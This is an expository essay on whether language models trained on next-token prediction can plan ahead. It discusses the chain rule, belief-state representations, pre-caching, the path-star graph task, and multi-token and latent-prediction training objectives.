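A more careful critic can give up the second premise and still hold that the objective matters. The objective makes some capacities much more likely to develop than others, even though it doesn't specify a system's capacities. Lin describes language models as having built-in biases that come from their objective, design and training data. Placing line breaks fits this description well, because fixed-width text is common in training data and every line of it rewards a model for predicting where the line ends. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be so clear because the model does this natural task so well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which compared several openly available models, found that size alone does not determine how well they place line breaks.

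Training also does not necessarily produce everything that would lower the loss. Suppose eight characters are left on the line, and the next word is "aluminum" with a probability of 0.5, "titanium" with 0.3 and "tin" with 0.2. Only "tin" fits, because the space before the word also counts. An ideal predictor would add up the probabilities of the words that are too long and give the line break 0.8. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by comparing its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The model does not seem to add up the probabilities, and its decision appears to depend on the length of the most likely next word, a good shortcut that ignores the alternatives. Someone who reasoned only from what the objective rewards would have credited the model with a more general method than it has.

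So we need evidence that a model has a capacity, even when that capacity would be useful for prediction. Millière and Buckner, who reject the deflationary argument, agree. They start from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now known as Blockhead, which holds a conversation by looking up answers that its programmers prepared for every possible question. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however well it talked. Neural networks can memorise millions of examples, even ones with random labels, so a model that passes an exam may only have memorised the answers. Millière and Buckner propose to assume by default that a model works like Blockhead, and then to see whether evidence can refute this. Researchers on animal behaviour similarly try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting an animal with reasoning.

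A default is only a starting point, though, and doesn't justify saying that models *cannot* plan. That claim covers every model and every text, and the training objective alone doesn't support it. Millière and Buckner argue that facts about a network before training, such as its objective, design and size, often cannot settle what it will be able to do. They look instead at how trained models behave and what researchers find inside them.

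The second premise fails, but the critics' other doubts remain because they don't depend on it. A model could plan its sentences and still lack communicative intent, and it could track the plot of a story without being able to check whether a pot is full. On reasoning, Shanahan wrote that the only way to trust a language model's arguments fully would be to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism whose steps follow the logic of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues have come close to this in one model for counting characters, where the right answer is easy to define. Planning is harder to study this way because a sentence can have many good endings, and the researcher has to find out which one, if any, the model had planned.

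## What a perfect next-token predictor would have to represent

A perfect next-token predictor would give every possible next token exactly the probability it has, given all the text so far. It would still often guess the next word wrong. If a story is about to report a fair coin toss, the right probabilities are 0.5 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", and nothing in the earlier text can improve on that. No real model is perfect in this sense, but one that was would have to take into account a good deal about text that nobody has written yet.

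### Any text can come out one token at a time

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole text, made of the tokens r1 to rn, into next-token probabilities:

P(r1, r2, …, rn) = P(r1) × P(r2 | r1) × P(r3 | r1, r2) × … × P(rn | r1, …, rn−1)

The bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(r2 | r1) is the probability of the pair divided by the probability of r1, so multiplying it by P(r1) gives the probability of the pair. The same step works for every later token.

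The rule holds whether or not the writers planned their texts. Suppose a writer of very short detective stories always chooses the culprit first, picking the gardener in half the stories and the cook in the other half. Then she plants a clue. If the gardener did it, the detective finds mud on the carpet in 80% of the stories and flour in the other 20%. If the cook did it, these figures are reversed. The last word of each story names the culprit. Out of 100 stories, about 40 have mud and the gardener, 40 have flour and the cook, and 10 have each of the two misleading combinations.

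A next-token predictor can produce the same stories without choosing a culprit first. It writes "mud" or "flour" with a probability of 0.5 each. It then writes "gardener" with a probability of 0.8 after "mud" and 0.2 after "flour". A story with mud and the gardener therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as before. Someone who read thousands of stories from both sources could not tell which came from the writer with a plan.

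Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the chain-rule defence of next-token prediction. They find it tempting because it covers any imaginable distribution, including human language and problem-solving, if the predictor has enough context, memory and computing power. They also point out that it addresses only what a next-token predictor can express, not whether training will find the right probabilities.

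The chain rule shows that a system can produce planned text one token at a time. It does not by itself show that a perfect predictor plans, because the same detective stories can come from a process with a plan or from one without.

### The article depends on the noun

The correct probability for the next token is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it. Suppose "Someone who handles financial records is" can end in only three ways: "an accountant" with a probability of 0.5, "an auditor" with 0.2 and "a bookkeeper" with 0.3. A perfect predictor then has to give "an" a probability of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3. If "auditor" became less likely and "bookkeeper" more likely, the probability of "an" would have to fall, although neither noun is in the text yet.

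Once the draw has produced "an", "bookkeeper" is no longer possible. The predictor has to divide the other two probabilities by 0.7, which gives "accountant" 0.71 and "auditor" 0.29. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.71 gives the original 0.5 for "accountant", apart from rounding.

A predictor that ignored the nouns and gave "a" and "an" a probability of 0.5 each would have an average loss of 0.69 on the article. With the correct probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, the average loss is 0.61, the lowest possible. So the training objective penalises a wrong estimate of the coming noun one token before the noun appears, even though the formula includes only the next token.

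For longer texts, the sum covers every way in which the text could go on:

P(next token | text so far) = sum of P(continuation | text so far), over all continuations that begin with that token

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token continuations and 10^50 possible ten-token ones. A perfect predictor has to output a probability equal to this sum, but it doesn't have to compute the terms one by one. It could store 0.7 for a sentence it had seen many times. For a new sentence, it needs another way to get the number, such as representing which occupations fit the description and how each word begins. A real model may only approximate the number, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to when it predicts line breaks.

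### The same equation as in planning

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) connects this sum with the mathematics of planning. An energy-based model scores complete responses, and the softmax formula, applied to all possible responses at once, turns the scores into probabilities. Such a model inherently looks ahead because it scores whole sequences, while a next-token model scores only one token at a time. Blondel and colleagues prove that for every energy-based model there is exactly one next-token model that assigns the same probabilities to responses, and vice versa.

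The conversion works as follows. Let *r* be the part of the score that a token earns on its own, and *q* the score that the next-token model has to give it. Then

q(text, token) = r(text, token) + V(text + token)

where V, the value of a text so far, is the logarithm of the sum of e^q over all tokens that could come next. If the token ends the response, V drops out. Since each V depends on the *q* scores one step later, the calculation has to start from the ends of all possible responses and work backwards.

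In the example above, suppose an energy-based model scores "an accountant" at log 5, "an auditor" at log 2 and "a bookkeeper" at log 3, and that the articles themselves contribute 0. The value after "an" is log(5 + 2) = log 7, and the value after "a" is log 3. These values are therefore the scores the articles need, and they depend only on the nouns that can follow. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.7 for "an" and 0.3 for "a".

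Reinforcement learning researchers call this formula a soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best situation it can lead to, and many planning algorithms work by solving it. The soft version counts all the options but gives better ones more weight. Blondel and colleagues show that for text, the equation follows from the chain rule.

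For a model that has only been pretrained, though, a position in a text has a high "value" if likely texts continue from it, regardless of anyone's goals. For example, a perfect predictor of a beginner's chess moves would satisfy the same equation even though it would lose its queen as often as the beginner does.

This changes when developers train the model further with a reward. In the usual form of this training, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each complete response by *e* to the power of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a scorer gives "a bookkeeper" a reward of 0.69, which doubles its weight, and gives the other two endings a reward of 0. The weights are now 5, 2 and 6, so the probability of "an" has to fall from 0.7 to 7/13, or 0.54. The article's probability changes because of the endings it leads to, even though the scorer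 did not score the articles separately.

Calculating the values exactly would take far too long, because the number of steps needed to turn an energy-based model into a next-token model grows exponentially with the length of the response. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^100 combinations. Training on example texts avoids the explicit calculation. Blondel and colleagues prove that the same distribution minimizes the loss for both kinds of model, so the scores of a next-token model that reached the minimum would incorporate the right values. They also trained tiny transformers of both kinds on artificial data, with so few tokens that they could compute the exact sums, and both kinds reached the same minimum.

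The proof treats the model as a table with a separate adjustable entry for every combination of context and token. A real network has far fewer weights than such a table has entries. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the network has a "dual task" because it must score the present token and also estimate the value of everything that could follow, using only the preceding text. They suggest that when next-token models fail to look ahead, the cause is difficulty reaching the objective's minimum rather than the objective itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan instead blame the training method. Both sides agree about the ideal predictor, so deciding between them requires experiments on learning.

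### Predicting can be harder than writing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, so a model trained on human text could need more ability than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes, such as "3233, 53, 61". The person who made the list picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them, but someone who has read only "3233" must factor it to predict "53". This is easy for four digits, but nobody knows a method that would let ordinary computers factor numbers of many hundreds of digits in a reasonable time.

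The same difference appears in less artificial texts. A scientist writing a results section records what the instruments showed, while a predictor given only the methods section must forecast the results. Like the scientist, doctors can record an unknown disease without understanding it, an example AGI Friday credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A writer can make a spelling mistake without effort, but predicting which mistake she will make requires knowing something about her.

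The list of primes also shows that the difficulty depends on the order of the text. Once "53" has appeared, a predictor can get "61" by division. If each entry gave the two primes first and their product last, the predictor wouldn't need to factor anything. It would spread its probability over the primes the writer might pick, then multiply them. As Noci, Bachmann and colleagues stress in *Thinking into the Future* (2026), predicting from left to right is only one way to split up the probability of a text. The chain rule works in any order, but some orders require much harder calculations than others. Predicting from left to right is hard whenever a writer states a result before the steps that led to it.

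Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that human ability sets a ceiling on what prediction can require. It is much weaker evidence about what a given network has learned, because a network with modest ability can get a respectable score even on a task with no upper limit. A network that cannot factor numbers loses a little on a few rare lists, and it may gain more from getting common phrases right. Similarly, a brain would need to know the physics of whatever a person looks at, including the readings of a particle detector, to predict everything that reaches the senses, but nobody concludes from this that every brain contains such knowledge.

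### Keeping track of what could come next

In the "accountant" sentence, the future matters because it changes the probability of the next token. Sometimes a predictor also needs information that makes no difference to the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why with simple artificial processes. In one of them, the tokens repeat a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know at first which of the three positions the process has reached. The observer's belief state is the probability of each position, given the tokens so far.

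Suppose the first two tokens are 0 and 1. The random digit must come next, because if the 0 had been the random digit, another 0 would have followed it. So the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the token after that is certainly 0. Now suppose the first two tokens are 1 and 0. The fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next, so the next token is again 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the token after that is 1 with probability 0.75. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would treat the two cases the same and do worse one step later.

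To predict every next token as well as possible, a system must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures, even if the difference will show only much later. This is a mathematical result for recurrent networks, which carry all their information about the past in one internal state. Shai and colleagues say it is much less obvious for transformers. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens each time it makes a prediction, so in principle it could work out the difference when needed instead of storing it in advance.

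They therefore trained small transformers and looked for belief states in their activity. In the most informative case, the training data repeated a pattern of two random binary digits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Using linear regression, a simple kind of probe, the researchers found the belief states in the activity of all the layers taken together, though not in any single layer. The distances between the network's representations of different belief states matched the distances between the ideal belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between the next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

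In a second process, with three hidden positions and three tokens, the ideal belief states form a fractal on a triangle. The fractal also appeared in the last layer of the trained network. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, so the regression alone did not produce it.

This is good evidence that training on next tokens can teach a network about more distant ones. But these networks dealt with at most five hidden positions and three tokens. Natural language has so many possible belief states that a transformer could at best hold a compressed version of them. *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025) extends the findings to a broader class of still toy processes. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the networks use the belief states to update their predictions, so the tests show only readable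 activity, the weakest of the levels that lead up to planning.

A belief state also differs from a plan, because a perfect predictor must distinguish possible futures but doesn't have to favour one in advance. For the sentence about financial records, it must assign a probability of 0.5 to "accountant", 0.2 to "auditor" and 0.3 to "bookkeeper", but the choice can wait until a word is drawn at random.

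### How much fits into a forward pass

None of these results account for how much computation it takes to find the right probabilities. A model predicts each token in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Noci and colleagues note that this gives every token the same amount of computation, which may be too little for difficult ones. During pretraining, this limit applies even to a sentence that took its author a week to work out.

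Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that for some texts, no realistic amount of computation per token is enough to predict the next token perfectly. They use logical formulas such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", which are solved by choosing "true" or "false" for each letter so that the whole formula is true. In a simplified version of their argument, every text consists of a formula followed by one of its solutions, which the writer picked at random from all of them. Such a text is easy to check by putting the values into the formula.

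Predicting the first value of the solution is harder. For this formula, 11 of the 16 possible assignments work, and A is true in 8 of them, so a perfect predictor, again summing over futures, gives "true" a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73. With 100 letters there are about 10^30 assignments, and computer scientists know of no method that always avoids exponential growth in the work as letters are added. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

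Lin and colleagues conclude that no standard next-token model can represent all such distributions exactly unless it becomes impractically large as the texts get longer. Their conclusion assumes, as most experts believe, that NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly, even with a compact table prepared in advance. If so, more data and computing power during training cannot remove the limit. An energy-based model can represent these texts easily because it only has to check them, but generating text from it is slow.

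The result shows that the chain-rule defence and a fixed amount of computation per token cannot both hold for every kind of text. It concerns the hardest cases as they grow. It doesn't show that everyday writing contains many such cases, and it isn't evidence against a model looking ahead by one word or one line.

A model can do more computation by writing intermediate steps before it answers, a method called chain of thought. Each step uses another forward pass, and the model can then read what it wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Without such steps, transformers can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC0, which under standard assumptions excludes some tasks that people find simple but tedious, such as following a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.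 The effect of each swap depends on where the last one left the ball, and a long enough list has more swaps than the network has layers.

A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to update it by one move at a time. More generally, the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input:

| Intermediate steps | What transformers can then solve |
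|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| in proportion to the logarithm of the input length | at most slightly more |
| in proportion to the input length | also any task that needs only a fixed number of internal states, such as the cups |
| up to any fixed power of the input length | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer with the right weights, so they don't show that training would find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for so many steps is likely to be impractical. The general problem with logical formulas is thought to fall outside even the last row of the table.

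Writing out intermediate steps helps a model answer a question, but it helps less when the model is predicting a text that someone else has already written. If the author worked out a solution on paper and published only the result, the model has to predict the answer right after the question, without writing any steps in between. The steps help only where the author included them in the text.

### Reasons that leave no trace

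Even with unlimited computation, a perfect predictor could learn from text only what affects the text. Suppose the writer of detective stories, who chooses the culprit first and plants a clue based on that choice, has a colleague who starts with the clue. He tosses a coin to choose between mud and flour, and decides on a culprit only when he reaches the last line, blaming the gardener in 80% of the stories with mud and 20% of those with flour. His stories come out in the same proportions as hers, so no number of stories could show which of them wrote any particular one.

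Shai and colleagues mention the general form of this problem, which is that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same stream of tokens. The stream does determine the smallest set of distinctions needed to predict it. So a perfect predictor has to represent a writer's plan to the extent that the plan shows in the text, now or later. If she had sometimes explained in an afterword how she built her stories, the difference between the two writers would matter for prediction. Real authors do often state their reasons, and their plans usually leave more traces than a single clue, but some of what went on in their minds never affects what they write.

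Next-token prediction therefore has no limit in principle only if the predictor has unbounded memory and computing time, and even then only for what the text determines. This ideal case is enough to refute the claim that producing one token at a time prevents a system from producing planned text. But a real network has a fixed number of layers, and its weights are whatever gradient descent found. We can't determine from the mathematics of the ideal predictor whether such a network already represents "accountant" when it writes "an".

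## What training on next tokens rewards, and where it fails

A perfect predictor considers "accountant" when it computes the probability of "an". A real network does so only if gradient descent has adjusted its weights that way. Although the pretraining loss compares each prediction with a single token, training can push a transformer to prepare for later tokens, because the transformer keeps using the activity it computed at earlier positions. But on one very simple puzzle, ordinary training fails to teach any lookahead.

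### How later errors change earlier computation

When a transformer predicts the tenth token of a text, it draws on its activity at all the earlier positions. If it gives the correct token too low a probability, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected that probability. A change could have helped by improving the calculation at the newest position, or by making the activity at an earlier position, such as the third, more useful for predicting the tenth token. The update combines these effects, so an error on the tenth token also adjusts what the network computes at the third position.

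Because the network uses the same weights at every position, the full update is a sum:

update = sum of the effects of the computation at position *i* on the loss at position *j*, over every *i* and every *j* from *i* onwards

During training, the error at each position adjusts the computation at that position and at every earlier one. A text with 64 predictions therefore has 2,080 pairs of error and computation, and in 2,016 of them the error comes later than the computation it adjusts. But in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured these effects over the training of a model with 410 million parameters, and found that the part of the update that served the present token was consistently larger than the part that served later ones.

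Pretraining rewards a model for computing information at each position that helps predict text somebody else wrote, including parts that come much later. Because that text is fixed, later errors cannot change the earlier tokens, so pretraining never rewards the model for choosing a word that makes the rest of the sentence easier to finish.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

When a network's activity at one position helps it predict a later token, there are two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. For example, in the text "17 times 23, rounded to the nearest ten, is 390", computing 391 at "23" doesn't help predict the comma, but it helps predict "390". With breadcrumbs, the network computes something to predict the next token, and the result happens to be useful again later. A model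 that represents the topic of finance to predict "records" can use the same information to predict "accountant" later.

To tell how much each contributes, Wu and colleagues trained networks with the signal from later errors removed. Such a network can still use its earlier activity when it predicts the tenth token, but an error there no longer adjusts how it computed the activity at the third. Any help from earlier activity must then come from breadcrumbs. The researchers prove that if the loss is shaped roughly like a single smooth bowl, this training leads to a network whose computation at each position serves only the prediction made there. Real networks don't meet that condition, so only experiments support using the method on them.

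They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number *x* and a switch. It has to output *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. The sine of the current number is never needed at its own position. But a network with two layers can compute one sine at every position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. If it waited until the switch came on, it would have to compute ten sines in a single layer.

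In the hardest version, the switch was on with a probability *p* of 0.01, so about 90% of the sines were never used (0.99^10 is 0.90). The network with ordinary training still learned to compute them. Its loss, divided by *p* to make the versions comparable, was 0.096, against 1.10 for the short-sighted network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. A linear probe could recover the sine of the current number from the first layer, but the sines of earlier numbers only from the second. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because a random number has almost no linear relation to the sine of ten times that number.

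So a loss that scores only present predictions can teach a network to compute things that aren't useful until later. But the task leaves a small network little alternative, and predicting ordinary language might not require anything similar. To test this on real text, Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with short-sighted training, which correspond to typical probabilities of 3.8% and 3.3% for the right token. A version with no access to its activity at earlier positions reached only 5.33, or 0.5%. The short-sighted model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of access to the past, which means that most of this benefit came from breadcrumbs, information computed for the present prediction that also helps later ones.

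The short-sighted model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the present token, but fell behind as the passage went on. The researchers also trained a network that used the trained ordinary model's activity at earlier tokens, so it didn't need to prepare for later ones. Its loss was 3.26, which means that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on present tokens by only about 0.02.

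The difference was much larger in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained the same small design to multiply numbers written backwards and padded with zeros, so that 73 became "3 7 0 0". While the network reads padding, the next token is trivial to predict, so it can use the computation to work out the product. Padding five-digit numbers to ten digits improved the ordinary model, which then got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers exactly right. The short-sighted model fell from 39% to 5%, probably because the longer input made the relevant digits harder to pick out and the extra positions didn't help it.

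Pre-caching also seems to matter more in larger models. The researchers took openly available Pythia language models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each one further on ten million passages of 64 tokens, once in the ordinary way and once short-sightedly. From 70 million parameters upwards, the difference in loss between the two versions grew with model size. All the models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so part of the difference may come from short-sighted training disrupting skills they already had. The passages were also too short to show preparation for anything more than 63 tokens away. Even the largest model is small by current standards, so the result shows a trend but doesn't provide an estimate for the models people now use.

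Pre-caching alone is not enough to count as latent planning, but it refutes one argument against planning, that the next-token loss does not reward a network for preparing for later tokens.

### Do small errors add up?

A well-known objection is that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If a model has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong token at each step, its chance of producing 200 tokens without a mistake is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have made this argument, and older research on imitation learning contains versions of it.

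The arithmetic is right, but it counts every departure from one particular text as an error. If a novelist wrote "old house" and the model writes "ancient house", the story can still go on. The argument is stronger for a proof or a computer program, where one wrong symbol can spoil everything after it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a different problem with using compounding errors to show that models can't plan. The argument assumes a model that predicts the next token correctly 99% of the time when the text so far is correct. Such a model predicts extremely well, and if the text follows a plan, it has nearly learned the plan. It doesn't execute the plan reliably, but software around the model could help by checking each step and going back after a mistake. If a perfect checker allowed one more attempt at each token, and the attempts were independent, the chance of error would fall to 0.01%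 per token, or about 2% over 200 tokens.

In a stronger version of the argument, one mistake makes the next more likely because teacher forcing never gives a model practice in continuing from its own errors. Researchers have tried to address this by mixing the model's own output into its training, and reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses. But both versions assume that teacher forcing produces an accurate predictor in the first place, and Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which it doesn't.

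### A puzzle with two arms

Their path-star task uses a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows, or edges. Several separate arms run outwards from a central node. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Here is a graph with two arms:

- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 90
- 17 → 29 → 71 → 5 → 36

The model gets only a shuffled list of edges, each with the node nearer the centre first:

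63 90 | 17 29 | 71 5 | 8 63 | 5 36 | 17 42 | 29 71 | 42 8

It also gets the start, 17, and the goal, here 90. The correct answer is 17, 42, 8, 63, 90.

The first step from the start could be 42 or 29, and you can't tell which without following the arms. The puzzle is easy if you work backward from the goal, 90. Only one edge ends in 90, and it begins with 63. The edge that ends in 63 begins with 8, and the edge that ends in 8 begins with 42, so it takes only three lookups to find the first step.

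Under teacher forcing, however, the network predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its input. To predict 8, it receives 17 and 42, so it can find the one edge that begins with 42 and copy the other end. It can get 63 from 8 and 90 from 63 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The only node the network can't predict this way is 42, because two edges begin with 17.

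At first, the network makes errors on all four nodes after the start. The lookup is a simple operation, so gradient descent finds it quickly, and the errors on 8, 63 and 90 almost disappear. Those errors were the signal that could have taught the network to prepare the path in advance, because later errors can change earlier computation, as they did in the task with the sines. Almost all the remaining loss is on the first step, where it is 0.69 for a network that gives 42 and 29 equal probabilities.

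To do better, the network has to combine three lookups, from 90 to 63 to 8 to 42. Suppose it could perform ten different operations at each stage, of which only "find the node that leads to this one" is right. Only one of the 1,000 possible combinations works. Getting two of the three stages right still produces an arbitrary node, so it doesn't lower the loss. Gradient descent depends on small improvements, and here there are hardly any. With 20 nodes on each path, the network needs 18 lookups, which gives 10^18 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a general result of this kind, but they list exceptions. For example, a network already biased toward repeating one operation at every stage would have only ten possibilities to try.

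A network that solved the puzzle would still have a loss of zero, the lowest possible. So the next-token objective rewards the right solution here, but training doesn't reach it.

### Reversing the path and hiding the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 of these graphs: a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is a recurrent model rather than a transformer. They numbered the nodes at random, so memorised answers would not help on new graphs. In most settings the networks fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with *d* arms, their accuracy was close to 1/*d*, as if they had chosen an arm at random.

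The researchers then changed the training in two ways. In one, the network had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. In the other, they hid the answer, replacing the correct earlier nodes in the input with copies of a meaningless token, so that the network had to work out every node from the list of edges. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

| Arms | Nodes on each path | Ordinary training | Path reversed | Answer hidden |
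|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Reversing the path turns each step into a single lookup without changing the loss, the teacher forcing or the network. With the path reversed, the two smaller networks also learned the task on all graphs except those with 20 arms. The failure is therefore limited evidence against next-token training, because a network trained only on next tokens can learn the task when the tokens come in a helpful order. It fails when the one hard decision comes first and makes everything after it trivial.

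Hiding the answer is a more drastic change, and it often made the task too hard to learn. The small transformer learned only the simplest graph, and Mamba learned none. But where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it had to compute the whole path before writing the first node. It learned the nodes near the goal first and then those further back. The nodes near the goal thus provided intermediate steps, which a model doesn't need in ordinary training because it can use the shortcut.

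Several checks support this explanation. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal (the graphs with 20 arms were again the exception). When they supplied the correct first node, the small transformer completed even 40-node paths with very few mistakes, so accumulating errors contributed little to the failure. They also trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, which made the shortcut unavailable, and it still guessed. The first node is therefore too hard to learn without the help that later nodes could give, and the shortcut removes that help.

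### How much ordinary text resembles the puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same happens with stories. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, fights him and loses. He then reveals that he was a double agent, under orders from an evil king, and lost on purpose. An author has to know this before writing the betrayal. During training, a model is given the betrayal and the confession before it has to predict the explanation, so it can learn to fit the explanation to them without learning to prepare for it. They conjecture that a model trained only on raw stories would write arbitrary twists and then contrived resolutions.

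They did not test this. They also acknowledge that they had not shown the failure in larger models of the time, such as Llama 2, and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Their one experiment outside graphs trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Hiding the answer let it learn from fewer examples than ordinary training did, and reversing the digits helped slightly more.

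Much of language differs from the puzzle in two ways that make learning easier. First, the revealed text leaves more to predict. Once "42" is in the input, the rest of the path is certain, but "an" could be followed by "accountant" or "auditor". To predict the noun, the network still has to learn which occupations go with financial records, and it can then use that knowledge one token earlier to predict the article. Second, partial knowledge improves predictions in language. A network with only a vague idea of the coming noun can already predict the article a little better than chance, whereas getting two of the three lookups right in the graph doesn't improve the prediction at all. A plot twist with a single hidden cause, set up hundreds of pages earlier, is closer to the graph.

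*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence on the first point. They replaced the arms with a binary tree, where the path divides at every intermediate node, so knowing one node is no longer enough to determine the next. On the original puzzle with two arms, ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. On the tree it began to learn, and improved with more data and larger networks. Removing the cheat helped, even though the model then had to make more decisions along the path.

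Other replies left the graph unchanged. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund showed that models trained with teacher forcing can learn the task in some alternative settings. For instance, training on the same graph with different goals helps, because only the goal can then explain why the answers differ. In a second paper in 2025, Frydenlund traced the failure to too much supervision from the easy nodes and presented several ways for ordinary left-to-right transformers to solve the task.

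In *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise one large graph in their weights during training, instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. After next-token training, the networks could find the right first step even for goals whose paths they had not been trained on. The researchers argue that the network places its representations of nodes on the same arm near each other, which turns a long chain of lookups into one step. Language models also store most of their knowledge in their weights, so the original puzzle may be a poor guide to how they handle familiar material.

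The original result still holds under the conditions Bachmann and Nagarajan tested. But these replies show that the failure depends on how the task presents the graph and the answer, and that next-token prediction alone is not enough to cause it.

### Adding to the next-token loss

Researchers have also responded by changing the objective. In multi-token prediction, a network has several outputs at each position, which predict the next token, the one after it and so on. The loss is the average over the next *k* tokens:

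loss = −(1/*k*) × [log P(next token) + log P(token after that) + … + log P(*k*th token ahead)]

With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary loss. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, the network still generates one token at a time, using only its next-token output. On the puzzle with two arms and five nodes on each path, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples. The method also did better than ordinary training in most settings on the binary tree, where there is no cheat to prevent, so preventing the cheat cannot be the only source of its advantage.

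To find that source, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with three nodes on each path. On this graph, the token after next is the goal, which the network can copy from the prompt. Learning to predict it teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the edge that ends at the goal and take the node before it, which is the correct first step. The ordinary loss entangles the learning signals for the two layers, and the network has trouble finding this solution. The extra prediction rewards one part of the solution separately.

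The benefit varies a great deal between tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to solve logical formulas, which Lin and colleagues used as an example of a problem that no realistic next-token model can solve perfectly. Networks with ordinary training solved 10% of the test formulas, while those trained to predict seven tokens solved 87%. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the success rate rose only from 60% to 65%.

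*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a method that supplements next-token training with predictions of the network's own activity. A small second network receives the transformer's final activity at one position and the next token, and predicts the transformer's final activity at the next position. Training also adjusts the transformer so that its activity becomes easier to predict. The researchers prove that if the loss for these predictions and the next-token loss were both perfectly satisfied, the activity at each position would be a belief state, sufficient for predicting everything that follows. The next-token loss alone doesn't guarantee this.

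With 200,000 training graphs, this method solved nearly 100% of path-star puzzles with up to seven arms and seven nodes on each path. In the same comparison, multi-token prediction fell short of this on some graphs. In the researchers' version of Countdown, one step of latent prediction raised accuracy from 33% to 55%. Most of the models' arithmetic errors came in the last equation. The researchers infer that a model often detects only at the end that it can't reach the target, and then writes a false equation that gives the required number.

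A further test used turn-by-turn records of taxi routes in Manhattan. Both an ordinary transformer and one with latent prediction always made legal turns when continuing familiar kinds of routes. The researchers then gave them new pairs of start and destination and replaced three-quarters of their turns with random legal ones. The ordinary model produced valid routes in 85% of cases and the latent-prediction model in 95%. Models with perfect next-token scores can therefore differ in how well they have learned the map.

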